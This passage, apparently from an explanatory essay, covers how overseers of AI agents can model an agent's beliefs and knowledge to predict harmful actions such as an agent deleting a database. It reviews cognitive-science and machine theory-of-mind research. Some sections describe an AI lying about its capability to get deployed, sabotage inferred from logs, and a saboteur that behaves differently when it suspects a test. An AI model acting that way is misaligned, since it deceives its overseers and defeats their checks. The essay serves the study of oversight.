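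The scores measure agreement with human observers, not success in predicting what anyone did. The students were triangles moving along paths that the researchers had chosen, and the analysis left out five scenarios in which no rational agent would have taken the path shown. The experiments are good evidence that people interpret behaviour in roughly this way, but not that their interpretations are correct. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate how rational others are.

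### Networks that learn to predict mistaken agents

Tests on artificial agents can compare predictions with what the agents do. In an early example from 2018, Rabinowitz and colleagues built ToMnet, a network that makes such predictions, without programming into it how an agent perceives or plans.

Each agent had to reach a particular square in a grid world before collecting the object it preferred, and could see only two squares in each direction. When it reached the square, there was a one-in-ten chance that the objects elsewhere would swap places. The agent often changed course if the swap happened within view, but if it happened out of view, the agent's next move was the same as it would have been without the swap.

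ToMnet's input included every swap, yet it predicted this pattern in 40 agents that were not in its training data. Its main error was to overestimate how much swaps just out of view affected the agents. When the researchers mixed agents with different ranges of vision, ToMnet had to infer each agent's range from its past behaviour, and its predictions adjusted for the differences roughly correctly. It did about as well even when its training had included no swaps, so it hadn't simply memorised what agents do after one. Rabinowitz and colleagues attributed this ability to observing competent agents with a limited view during training, rather than to anything special in the network's design.

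This version of ToMnet predicted an agent's actions without explicitly predicting its beliefs. To add these predictions, the researchers trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict the reports. They doubted this would scale, because it required access to the agents' beliefs during training and a separate prediction for everything an agent might have a belief about.

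*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with separate channels for beliefs and desires, which a user can edit. Doering and colleagues trained it on 2,040 trips by simulated pedestrians. Each pedestrian picks an activity, such as eating or studying, and then goes to one of four places for it, skipping any that it believes are closed. All 24 places are open, but some pedestrians believe that three to five of them are closed.

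The network infers a pedestrian's beliefs and desires from earlier trips, and uses them with the current path to predict the destination. On combinations of false beliefs that were absent from training, and with half the path visible, it predicted the right destination 34% of the time for familiar pedestrians and 38% for new ones. A similar network, trained on the same information but able to bypass the belief and desire channels, was right 28% and 29% of the time. The first network's advantage did not hold in a further comparison over five training runs, on combinations that had appeared in training, where it was right 20% of the time and the network with the bypass 25%.

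When Doering and colleagues removed the belief channel, accuracy on the standard tests changed by less than one percentage point. They explain that false beliefs are rare in the simulation, where most pedestrians correctly believe that most places are open. An AI monitor could show the same pattern. If an agent is well informed about nearly everything it does, a monitor that ignores the agent's beliefs will score almost as well on average as one that models them, even if the few commands it mispredicts are the ones that delete databases.

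The belief channel lets the user ask what a pedestrian would do if it thought a given place was closed, but the answers were weak. Marking the true destination as closed halfway through the trip lowered its predicted probability by only 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. The researchers then gave the simulated pedestrian the same edited beliefs and let it choose again. Its new destination was the network's top prediction in 6% to 9% of cases and among the top five in 35% to 37%, compared with 21% for five places picked at random. Edits to desires worked better, at least when false beliefs were common in the training data.

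### Beliefs about the overseer

The student looking for lunch isn't thinking about the people watching, and the agent in the disk example has no beliefs about what its overseer knows. An agent under evaluation may well have such beliefs and act on them. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends influence diagrams to represent this. An influence diagram is a graph of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows that show what affects what and what each party can see when it decides. The usual version for several parties assumes that they all know the same diagram to be correct. In the extended version, each party can have its own diagram and its own beliefs about which diagrams the others have.

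In their example, a human decides whether to deploy an AI system that has a 10% chance of being highly capable and otherwise has low capability. The AI reports its capability, and the human can see whether the report is true. The AI gets 1 if it is deployed and −1 if it is rejected. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying.

The AI has misunderstood the situation. It thinks the human is checking for dangerous capabilities, can't see the AI's capability directly, and would gain 1 by deploying a weak system and lose 5 by deploying a strong one. It also thinks the human sees the situation the same way.

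Two descriptions are enough to capture all of this, named Honesty and Danger after what the human is testing for in each. Honesty describes the real situation, in which the human is certain that Honesty is correct and the AI is certain that Danger is. Danger describes the situation as the AI imagines it, in which both are certain that Danger is correct. Because each description specifies which description each party believes, an overseer can work out what the AI thinks the human thinks the AI thinks, and so on to any depth, without writing out each level.

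Foxabbott and colleagues predict behaviour by starting from the innermost belief and working outwards. Suppose the AI thinks that the human expects truthful reports. It then expects the human to deploy any system that reports low capability, so its best response is to report low capability every time. The real human, who can see the truth, anticipates this and deploys the system only when the report is true. A highly capable AI will therefore report low capability and be rejected, although an honest report would have got it deployed.

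An overseer who looked only at the facts would expect honesty, because the facts give the AI every reason to be honest. An overseer who knew only that the AI wanted to be deployed would also fail to predict the lie. To predict it, the overseer has to know what the AI thinks the human is testing for.

Standard game theory has trouble with this case because it usually assumes that everyone starts from the same probabilities and that their beliefs differ only because they have since observed different things. Here, the AI assigns the real situation zero probability, whichever description is true. Shared starting probabilities would therefore have to assign it zero too, and the human could never come to believe in it. Nash equilibrium, in which each party's strategy is the best response to the others', doesn't require shared starting probabilities, but it allows the AI to expect the human to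 act at random in the imagined situation. Working outwards from the innermost belief rules that out, because it requires each party to expect the others to respond sensibly to their own beliefs.

This work is theoretical, with no experiments, and its result depends on the innermost assumption, that the AI thinks the human expects the truth. Anyone applying it has to supply that assumption and decide how many levels of belief a real agent considers. Even one extra level can matter in the disk example. If the agent believes that its overseer has already checked the inventory, it has less reason to look for itself. If that belief cut the chance of listing the folders from 30% to 5%, the risk to the database would rise from 0.63 to about 0.86.

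### Is the model too costly and too flexible?

Critics say this approach takes too much computation. Rabinowitz and colleagues gave the computation Bayesian methods require as one reason for training a network instead, since an observer has to keep up with the agent it is watching. Baker and colleagues accept that exact planning under uncertainty is intractable in general, but reply that their model describes which answer an observer should reach, not the steps for reaching it. An observer can use approximations, and existing software can find approximate plans for problems with millions of states. A separate question is whether an observer does better to track only what the agent knows, rather than what it believes.

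The other complaint is that the model has too many free parameters. Someone has to choose the agent's starting probabilities, its utilities and β, and with enough freedom in those choices, almost any action can be made to look rational. For instance, the model can explain the deletion of the customer database equally well by a desire to sabotage or by a belief based on an old inventory.

Baker and colleagues guarded against this by fitting the model to some scenarios and scoring it on others, over 100,000 random splits. They had the model start by treating the possible beliefs and desires as roughly equally likely, instead of tuning these assumptions to each scenario. In the second experiment, they also tested the model on a kind of question they hadn't developed it for. These precautions are a good response to the objection that the model could have fitted any result, but the experiments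 used a small world in which the observer knew exactly what the walker could see.

Ho and Griffiths review evidence for another advantage of assuming some structure. In a 2015 competition to predict people's choices between gambles, entrants had only 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, and models based on psychology tended to beat general-purpose machine learning. With about 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing theory, but a model that combined the classic theories did equally well with much less data. Assumptions about how an agent decides can therefore make up for a shortage of examples, which matters to an overseer who has seen an agent delete only a handful of backups.

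The assumptions have to be roughly right. Doering and colleagues compared their network with a Bayesian planner that they gave an accurate rule for how the pedestrians walk. With the whole path visible, the planner identified the destination 94% of the time, against 52% and 56% for the network. Nobody has such a rule for a real agent. Ho and Griffiths say the assumption of rationality is false for people, and the usual corrections, such as allowing for the effort of thinking, add parameters.

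An overseer of AI agents can at least measure some of them. The 30% chance that the agent will list the folders is a frequency, so the overseer can estimate it by giving the agent the same task many times on a copy of the disk and counting how often it lists the folders first.

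## Predicting from what the agent knows, and when modelling beliefs pays

An overseer who models beliefs tracks both the actual state of the disk and what the agent believes that state to be. For most commands the two are identical, so tracking the second is wasted effort. With the knowledge-tracking model, the overseer records only the actual state and marks which facts about it the agent knows.

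Phillips and colleagues argue that attributing knowledge is more basic than attributing belief in how people and other primates understand one another. Many philosophers have assumed the opposite, that to judge that John knows where his keys are, we first work out what he believes and then check that the belief is true and well founded. If that were right, nobody could attribute knowledge without being able to attribute belief, and judging what someone knows should take at least as long as judging what they believe.

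### Apes, children and response times

In one experiment that Phillips and colleagues review, chimpanzees competed for hidden food. They went for the better food more often when their competitor had not seen where it ended up, so they could tell a competitor who knew from one who didn't. But they did not distinguish a competitor with a false belief from one who was right only by luck, because the food had left its container and returned without the competitor seeing. Rhesus monkeys show a similar pattern. When a person has watched an object go into one of two boxes and then reaches into the other, the monkeys look longer, which suggests surprise. If the object moves to the other box while the person is looking away, the monkeys look equally long whichever box the person reaches into.

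*Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) discusses a study in which great apes passed a false-belief test that tracked where they looked. Phillips and colleagues, however, call the evidence on apes mixed, partly because tests of this kind have given unreliable results in humans. They found no evidence that monkeys understand beliefs.

Children also seem to understand knowledge before belief. Six-month-olds who see someone reach for one of two objects expect that person to choose it again, but only if the person could see both objects. Children say "know" before they say "think", and at three they can often answer questions about who knows what, about a year before they pass false-belief tests. The order is the same in deaf children, autistic children and children from several non-Western cultures.

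A variant of the Max story gives more specific evidence. While Max is away, his sister takes his chocolate out of the red cupboard and considers putting it in the green one, but then puts it back. Max is right about where it is, so a child who predicted from either his belief or the facts would say "the red cupboard". Children aged four to six, who have no trouble with ordinary knowledge, often get this wrong. The mistake makes sense if they stopped treating Max as knowing where the chocolate was when it moved, and did not resume when it was put back.

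The main evidence in adults is that they judge what someone knows faster than what someone thinks. Phillips, Knobe and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence for evaluations of knowledge prior to belief*, had about 700 people read short stories and judge as fast as they could whether a sentence about each was true. In one story, Mira points her telescope at Neptune, and the sentence was either "Mira knows she is looking at Neptune" or "Mira thinks she is looking at Neptune". Correct answers took an average of 2,508 milliseconds for "knows" and 2,587 for "thinks". The result also held in French, where the word for "think" is more common than the word for "know".

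The speed advantage of "knows" varied widely between the stories. When Mira had no idea what she was looking at, readers responded about 180 milliseconds faster to "knows" than to "thinks". They were also faster when she was right, but that may be because "thinks" sounds odd about someone who plainly knows. When she mistook Neptune for Mercury, the gap was only 15 milliseconds and not statistically reliable. The researchers suggest that readers have to work out a mistaken person's belief just to follow the story. An overseer who already has to work out an agent's mistaken belief would gain little speed by asking what the agent knows instead.

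Turri's *Knowledge Attributions and Behavioral Predictions* tested people's predictions directly. In the first experiment, 403 people read about Laurie, who is tracking a man called Josh and either does or doesn't get the information about where he went. They rated whether she knows where he is, whether she thinks he is there, and whether she will say so. Their ratings of her knowledge predicted what they expected her to say better than their ratings of her belief did (standardised weights of 0.53 and 0.36). In the second experiment, people judged a prediction 57 milliseconds faster after reading that somebody "knows" the way than after reading that she "thinks" she does.

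These results show that people use what someone knows to predict what they will do, but they are weak evidence that people should. Laurie either has the information or lacks it, and the experiment doesn't compare either case with one in which she has it wrong. In the second experiment, the word "thinks" may have suggested that the driver was mistaken, which would have given readers a good reason to respond more slowly.

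### Why knowledge might be cheaper to track

Other researchers question how far the speed advantage extends. Bricker's *Knowledge and the Brain* reports a study that recorded electrical activity from people's scalps while they judged what a cartoon character knew or believed about objects on a table. Response times for the two kinds of judgement did not differ significantly, but differences in the brain signals suggest that belief judgements took more effort, probably because people had to suppress their own view of the scene.

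Westra proposes an explanation for the difference in *Why is knowledge faster than (true) belief?* When two people watch the same event, each can assume the other notices whatever they notice, so each can keep a single record for both of them. Someone who is mistaken needs a separate record, and so does someone who is right by luck, because their belief could easily stop matching the facts. The same applies to an agent with a live view of the disk. The overseer can assume the agent sees each change, but once the agent starts working from a saved copy, the overseer has to remember what was in that copy.

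Rakoczy and Proft (2022), in *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, accept that a simple form of knowledge tracking comes first, but think it omits the important point that someone can know a thing under one description and not another. Somebody who sees Clark Kent enter a house knows that Clark Kent is inside, but knows that Superman is inside only if they know the two are the same man. An agent might likewise know that folder A holds a system called Orion without knowing that Orion is the customer database. An overseer who marks the contents of A as "known" would wrongly expect the agent to leave that folder alone. Rakoczy and Proft predict that judgements about knowledge will lose their speed advantage whenever the description matters, and Westra expects the same.

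Sobel (2021), in *There's More to Consider than Knowledge and Belief*, points to numerous cases in which belief seems to develop before knowledge, though he does not present them as a direct challenge.

The most important qualification for an overseer is that Phillips and colleagues themselves think knowledge tracking is badly designed for predicting action, since it fails whenever the other person disagrees with you or is right for the wrong reason. In their view its main function is learning from others, because somebody who knows where the food is can lead you to it. An argument for predicting with it therefore has to show that it predicts well enough for the effort it takes, not just that it is basic.

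### The box task as a problem of limited information

Quillien and Taylor-Davies make this argument with the guessing task described earlier. In their notation, each round has these parts:

- *N* is the number of boxes.
- *B* is the box where the item starts, picked at random.
- *A* is 1 if the actor sees the item go in and 0 if not. The chance that *A* is 1 is *P(access)*.
- *D* is 1 if the item then makes an unseen move and 0 if not. The chance that *D* is 1 is *P(unseen move)*.
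- *S* is the box where the item ends up.
- *Y* is the box the actor chooses.

An actor that saw nothing chooses at random. According to Quillien and Taylor-Davies's supplement, an actor that saw the item put in a box returns to that box about 90% of the time and otherwise makes a mistake. The actor never suspects that the item has been moved, so it has no reason to check.

The observer sees *A*, *D* and *B*, but has to compress them into a short note, *Z*, and predict from the note. The note can carry only a limited amount of information, *C*, which is measurable in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In symbols, the researchers look for the way of writing notes that maximises

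*I(Y; Z | S)*, subject to *I(A, D, B; Z) ≤ C*

The first expression measures how much the note improves the observer's prediction of *Y*, given that the observer already knows *S*. The second measures how much information the note preserves about what the observer saw. Quillien and Taylor-Davies used an algorithm to search for the best notes at each level of capacity, then looked at what those notes recorded. They did not build "knowledge" or "belief" into the notes.

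The model doesn't count the resources the observer uses to represent *S*, because the observer already has its own reasons to know where the item is, such as wanting to eat it. If the actor saw the item go in and nothing has moved since, *B* and *S* are the same box, so recording *B* repeats something the observer already has. The observer uses fewer resources if it records only whether the actor is up to date and looks up the box in *S*. This result depends largely on leaving *S* out of the count. When Quillien and Taylor-Davies included it, knowledge tracking no longer emerged.

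With *S* free, it emerged in many settings. Low-capacity observers recorded information about *A* and *D* and almost none about *B*, so they had two kinds of note, in effect "knows" and "doesn't know". This was most common when unseen moves were rare and actors had low to moderate access. It was also more common with more boxes, because more boxes mean more possible beliefs to record.

### Four simulated experiments

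Quillien and Taylor-Davies tested three of these observers, with capacities of 0, 0.5 and 1, in a world with three boxes, a 0.2 chance of access and a 0.05 chance of an unseen move. The table shows where each observer expected the actor to go.

| What has happened | No capacity | Low capacity | High capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actor knows where the item is | Leans towards the item's box | Item's box | Item's box, more strongly |
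| Actor has a false belief | Leans towards the item's box | Almost even | Box where the actor last saw it |
| Actor saw nothing | Leans towards the item's box | Almost even | Even |
| Actor is right by luck | Leans towards the item's box | Almost even | Item's box |

The observer with no capacity makes the same prediction every time. Given the task's probabilities, it should assign about 44% to the item's box and 28% to each of the others, because on average across all situations, actors choose the item's box most often.

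This produces the odd result in the last row, where the item leaves its box and comes back. The actor returns to that box about 90% of the time, but the low-capacity observer has recorded that the actor "doesn't know" and gives each box a probability of roughly a third. It therefore does worse than the observer that processes nothing. Recording the actor's ignorance is usually a good policy, but here it discards a correct answer.

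The low-capacity observer resembles apes and monkeys, which also struggle when somebody is right by luck. It matches three-year-olds less well. They confidently expect Max to look where the chocolate is, whereas the low-capacity observer is only slightly biased towards the item's box. Quillien and Taylor-Davies accept that this bias is probably too small to explain the children's error. A strong bias would not help the observer, because ignorant actors are common in these settings and often choose other boxes.

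The task also makes ignorance simpler than it usually is. As noted in the supplement, an actor may know that the item is not in one of the three boxes without knowing which of the other two it is in. An observer that records only that the actor doesn't know the location would still spread its prediction over all three. An overseer could make the same mistake with an agent that has looked in folder C and ruled it out.

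### Representing beliefs only when necessary

The high-capacity observer got all four cases right, but it did not always record what the actor believed. Quillien and Taylor-Davies found that such observers combine two strategies. One is to check whether the item has moved, record "knows" if it hasn't, and record the box where the actor thinks it is if it has. The other is to record that box whenever the actor saw the item go in, without checking for a move. Both strategies give the best possible predictions. The more common unseen moves were, the more observers relied on the second strategy rather than the first.

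A short calculation, not in the paper, shows why. It gives the average number of bits each kind of note needs when there are three boxes and the observer records it without error.

| What the note records | Access 0.2, unseen move 0.05 | Access 0.9, unseen move 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only whether the actor knows | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Whether the actor knows, and the believed box after a move | 0.80 | 2.08 |
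| The believed box whenever the actor saw the item | 1.04 | 1.90 |

When moves are rare, tracking knowledge and adding beliefs only where needed takes 0.1 bits more than tracking knowledge alone, and it predicts everything except the actor's guesses and slips. When half the items move, checking for moves uses more bits than it saves, and the observer does better to record the belief every time.

Quillien and Taylor-Davies think human adults may also use a hybrid strategy, tracking knowledge by default and working out beliefs when they have to. A monitor could do this by logging when the agent last read each file and when the file last changed. If the file hasn't changed since the agent read it, the monitor can predict from the current version. Otherwise, it retrieves the version the agent read. In the disk example, the engineer's move came after the agent read the inventory, so the monitor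 would go back to the old entry, which lists A.

### How much accuracy belief modelling adds

Bits measure the observer's effort, but an overseer will also want to know how many predictions would improve. For the same task, this can be calculated exactly if the agent never slips. The following derivation is not one of Quillien and Taylor-Davies's results.

Compare an overseer who always predicts the item's true location, as the objective-reasons model does, with one who predicts from the agent's belief.

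1. If the agent saw nothing, it chooses at random, and both overseers are right one time in *N*.
2. If the agent saw the item go in and the item is still in that box, or has returned to it, both overseers are right.
3. If the agent saw the item go in and the item is now in another box, only the overseer who models belief is right.

The whole difference therefore comes from the last case. It requires access, an unseen move, and a random draw that picks one of the other *N* − 1 boxes:

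*Loss of accuracy = P(access) × P(unseen move) × (N − 1) ÷ N*

This is also the probability that the agent has a false belief. Quillien and Taylor-Davies omit the final fraction from that probability, so they also count cases where the item lands back in its original box as false beliefs.

With three boxes and the probabilities from the experiments (0.2 for access and 0.05 for an unseen move), the loss is 0.2 × 0.05 × 2/3, or about 0.7 percentage points. If those probabilities are instead 0.9 and 0.5, the loss is 0.9 × 0.5 × 2/3, or 30 percentage points.

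| Access | Unseen move | Always predict the true location | Track knowledge, guess if the agent lacks it | Model belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 46.0% | 46.0% | 46.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 93.3% |

An overseer who tracks what the agent knows is right exactly as often as one who always predicts the item's true location. After an unseen move, the first overseer guesses and is right one time in three. The second is also right one time in three, because the item lands back in its old box that often.

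Knowledge tracking does warn the overseer when a prediction is unreliable. In this task, the prediction is certain to be right when the agent is marked as knowing the location, but right only a third of the time otherwise. An overseer who always predicts the true location is equally confident in both cases. The warning may be enough if stopping the agent causes little disruption, but in the first setting it would apply to 81% of predictions, mostly because the agent saw nothing.

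Giving an agent more information also increases the chance that it will hold a false belief, unless somebody keeps that information current, because an agent that has seen nothing cannot be wrong about what it saw. Operators usually give agents the files they need, so the agents' situation is closer to the second row of the table than the first.

### When belief modelling is worth the cost

A gain of 0.7 points may still be worth paying for if the mistakes are expensive. Modelling beliefs pays when

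*P(false belief) × cost of a misprediction > cost of modelling beliefs*

Suppose working out what an agent believes before a command runs takes $20 of an overseer's time. In the first setting, if a wrong prediction could destroy a $10,000 database, the expected saving is about $67 per command, so the work is worthwhile. If the prediction could only destroy a folder that costs $200 to restore, the expected saving is $1.33, which is less than the work costs. In the second setting, the expected saving for the same folder is $60, so modelling beliefs is worthwhile.

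If logs show which commands rely on something that has changed since the agent saw it, the overseer can use a hybrid strategy and work out the agent's belief only for those commands. They make up 1% of commands in the first setting, so the average cost falls to $0.20. The effort is then worthwhile even for the $200 folder, provided that checking the logs costs less than the remaining $1.13.

The loss from a misprediction here includes only what a correct prediction would have prevented. It is zero if the overseer would have stopped the command anyway or could not have stopped it in time. The rule also assumes that the overseer identifies the agent's belief correctly. If the overseer does so only half the time, the expected reduction in loss is half as large.

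That assumption is generous. The observers in the box task see directly whether the actor had access and which box it saw, and are limited only in how much they can record. An AI monitor can probably store a second map of the disk easily, so its main difficulty is likely to be finding out what belongs on that map.

### What makes false beliefs common in AI deployments

Quillien and Taylor-Davies do not discuss AI agents, so an overseer has to estimate the probabilities for a particular deployment. Four common features of AI agent deployments can make false beliefs more likely.

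The most familiar case is stale context. An agent's context is the text it has available when it acts. A file it read hours ago stays there unchanged, even if someone has since edited the file on disk. If there is a 1% chance each hour that somebody changes the relevant entry, the chance of an unseen change is 1 − 0.99^24, or about 21%, after a day and just over 50% after three days. When an engineer moves a backup on purpose, it is unlikely to end up in the same folder, so the fraction (*N* − 1) ÷ *N* is no longer needed. An agent that had a 0.9 chance of reading the inventory would have about a 19% chance of a false belief after one day if it never checked again. If it rechecked before 95% of its deletions, the chance would fall to about 1%.

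Errors caused by summarised memory are harder to detect. When a long task outgrows the context, software may replace the earlier text with a summary. If the original said "the backup is in A until Friday's move" and the summary says "the backup is in A", the agent will be wrong on Saturday, even if it read the correct information and the move went as planned. A monitor that only compares reading times with file changes would miss this error if the file stayed the same. To catch it, the monitor would also have to keep the summary and compare it with the original.

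A false statement in its prompt can mislead an agent from the start. Suppose an operator's standing instructions describe a nightly job that copies every database, but the job stopped a month ago. The agent may delete folders less cautiously because it expects that it can restore them. Every copy of the agent with the same instructions can make the same mistake, so one outdated sentence may cause hundreds of bad deletions. The overseer should count all of these deletions when estimating the harm from a misprediction, which can justify checking the instructions even if they are rarely wrong.

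In simulated tests, the false information is deliberate. Evaluators may invent a company and its customers and tell an agent that the database is live. The evaluators know that nothing is at stake, but an agent that believes the story has reason to protect the data. To predict what it will do, they have to reason from the story, unless the agent has worked out that it is in a test. The reverse error is more damaging, because an agent that mistakes a live disk for a practice copy may delete the real database, thinking that this does no harm.

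## Whether an overseer can find out what an agent believes

The 63% chance that the agent would delete folder A depended on estimates of what it had read and whether it would check the disk. If the overseer has misjudged what the agent believes, the belief-desire model will produce a wrong prediction with high confidence. To improve the estimates, the overseer needs evidence about the agent itself, and can look for it in the record of what the agent saw, its behaviour, its words, and the activity inside its network.

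### The record of what the agent saw

A log lists the files an agent opened, the messages it received and the results of its commands. It is the easiest kind of evidence to check, and it is most useful for showing what an agent does not know. The engineer moved the backup during the task, so the agent can't have learned about the move in training. If the log is complete and contains no trace of the move, the agent can at most suspect that something has changed.

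A log is worse at showing what an agent does believe. The copy that misread "A" as "C" opened the same inventory as the copy that read it correctly, and their logs match until the first deletes C and the second deletes A. An agent can also overlook a correction in a long file, or read a statement and not believe it.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives examples of models that seem not to believe what they have read. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie, the model is told to play a secret service agent who knows about an incident at a secure facility, and the president asks whether the documents there are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that they were, but surrounded the answer with novelistic descriptions of its rigid posture and steady voice. Smith and colleagues doubt that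 the model believed it was guarding anything. When they asked several models whether such instructions were likely to turn up in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly found the instructions unconvincing, although being asked may itself have made them doubtful.

Other instructions do seem to change what a model takes to be true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. After the MASK scenarios, a message saying that it could stop roleplaying almost always got it to identify itself as Gemini. An evaluator who tells an agent that a database is live therefore can't know from that statement alone whether the agent believed it.

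### One act, several explanations

An overseer who sees only a harmful act can't tell whether the agent had a good goal and a false belief or a bad goal and a true belief. Without a log, for example, the overseer can explain the deletion of folder A equally well as a helpful agent's mistake or as sabotage.

Even if an agent wanted a bad outcome and caused it, it may not have intended to cause it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses an example that philosophers have discussed at length. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

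Ward and colleagues propose that, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have suited it just as well, had that action been guaranteed to produce the outcome. An overseer could test for this by rerunning the disk agent and truthfully telling it that the backup is already gone. An agent that only wanted to remove the backup would then have no reason to delete A, but a saboteur still would. The test relies on the agent adapting its behaviour well to the change, and a saboteur that suspects a test may choose not to delete A.

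*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the general argument that behaviour alone cannot reveal goals. It splits an agent into a reward function, which is what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The paper proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This is because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the agent wants. Watching for longer doesn't help, since the result holds even for an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

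Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour favours absurd explanations. The agent might want nothing and behave this way regardless, it might want to perform exactly the actions it performs, or it might hate all of those actions and be perfectly bad at getting what it wants. Each of these explanations is hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself, while a realistic account of the agent's goals and particular mistakes is much longer. A realistic account also has an opposite that is about equally simple and fits the same behaviour. For example, an agent that wants to protect the database and plans well behaves exactly like one that wants to destroy it and always chooses the worst available plan.

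To get any further, an observer has to assume something about how the agent reasons, and can't derive that assumption from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann, writing about inferring what people want, think people make such assumptions about each other all the time. An overseer can reasonably assume that an AI agent is competent, meaning that it does roughly what serves its goal given what it knows. This rules out the absurd explanations, but it doesn't distinguish the mistaken helper from the well-informed saboteur, because both are competent. To tell them apart, the overseer needs evidence about what the agent knew.

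### Working backwards from the deletion

Bayes' rule shows how much that evidence matters. Suppose the overseer starts with a 1% probability that the agent wants to destroy data, and assumes that such an agent would know where the database was and would certainly delete A. A benign agent deletes A with probability 0.63. Once A is gone, the probability of sabotage is

*0.01 × 1 ÷ (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.63) ≈ 0.016*

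The loss of the whole customer database should raise the overseer's suspicion only from 1% to about 1.6%, because a benign agent was likely to delete it anyway.

Now suppose the log shows that the agent listed the folders again just before the deletion, so it had seen that the database was in A. A benign agent with this information would delete A only by a slip, which might happen 1% of the time. If benign agents and saboteurs are equally likely to list the folders, the probability of sabotage is

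*0.01 × 1 ÷ (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.50*

An overseer can also use a log to clear the agent. A saboteur relying only on the old inventory would have attacked the folder listed there as holding the database, which was not A. Suppose such a saboteur would delete A only 1% of the time, by mistake, while a benign agent would almost certainly delete it.

| What the log shows | Benign agent deletes A | Saboteur deletes A | Probability of sabotage |
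| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| There is no log | 0.63 | 1 | 1.6% |
| Agent listed the folders first | 0.01 | 1 | 50% |
| Agent had only the old inventory | About 1 | 0.01 | 0.01% |

The deletion and the damage are the same in every row. An overseer can infer an agent's goals from its behaviour only if the overseer knows what information the agent had.

The 50% figure is sensitive to its inputs. If benign agents slip 5% of the time, it falls to 17%. If a saboteur always lists the folders because it has to find its target, while a benign agent lists them only 37% of the time, the figure rises to 73%. The overseer can measure the slip rate in test runs, but the 1% starting probability is much harder to justify.

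An overseer who knows an agent's goals can also use them to infer its beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that keep choosing well while the causes and effects around them change. An observer who knows what such an agent values can work out its model of the world from its choices. If the choices are always optimal, the observer can recover exactly the part of the model that bears on those values. Smith and colleagues point out that an animal's goal can usually be safely assumed to be food, safety or a mate, so an observer can infer a lot about its beliefs from its behaviour. With language models, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain.

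Behaviour clearly reveals some goals. Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, had a small language model play 36 kinds of character in a grid world, each with one of four motivations, such as wealth or speed, and one of nine moral outlooks. Other networks, trained on labelled examples, identified the motivation from the character's actions 98% to 100% of the time. They identified the moral outlook only 34% of the time, against 11% for guessing, partly because the same act can have several motives. For example, a character might help a stranger out of kindness or to gain an ally. Starace and Soule call the outlooks "belief systems", but these are values, not beliefs about facts, so the result doesn't show how well behaviour reveals a false belief. The high score for motivations depended on thousands of labelled runs, and an overseer is unlikely to have even a few from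 confirmed saboteurs.

### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

An overseer might hope to avoid the question of belief by watching an agent for long enough. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far this can go when the environment changes. Their assumptions are generous:

- The agent acts as if it has a model of what causes what, and picks the action that does best according to that model.
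- In the environment where the observer watched it, the model is right about the effects of every action. They call such an agent grounded.
- The observer can see the information the agent acts on, its actions and how well they turn out, and has examples of every available action.

Even then, many models can fit everything the observer has seen but disagree about the new environment. The observer can rule out an action only if some alternative beats it in all of these models. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if only one action is left.

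The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure affects the outcome and also has two levels, 0 and 1. Among the original patients, treatment 1 works for 60% and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI prescribes treatment 1. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at level 1. The table gives two models that fit the original data perfectly.

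| Patients | Treatment 0 works | Treatment 1 works | AI prescribes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original patients, either model | 40% | 60% | 1 |
| New patients, first model | 20% | 80% | 1 |
| New patients, second model | 80% | 40% | 0 |

Nobody can tell from the AI's past choices which model it has, so nobody can tell what it will prescribe.

In the original data, 40% of patients already had blood pressure at level 1. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half, so this group adds 0.2 to treatment 1's advantage across the whole population. For the other 60%, there is no evidence about either treatment at that level, so they could add anything from −0.6 to 0.6. The AI could therefore expect treatment 1 to do better by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4. Bellot and colleagues obtain the same limits from their general theorem.

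If the outcome is simply success or failure and the agent has no other information about the case, the theorem reduces to a short condition. Let *z* be the value that the new environment imposes. The observer can rule out action *e* if some other action *d* satisfies

*P(success and z | d) − P(success and z | e) > 1 − P(z | e)*

The left side is the advantage *d* has shown under the new conditions, and the right side is the share of cases the observer has never seen under those conditions. In the example, 0.2 is less than 0.6, so both treatments remain possible. With the same success rates at level 1, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two-thirds of the original patients had blood pressure at that level.

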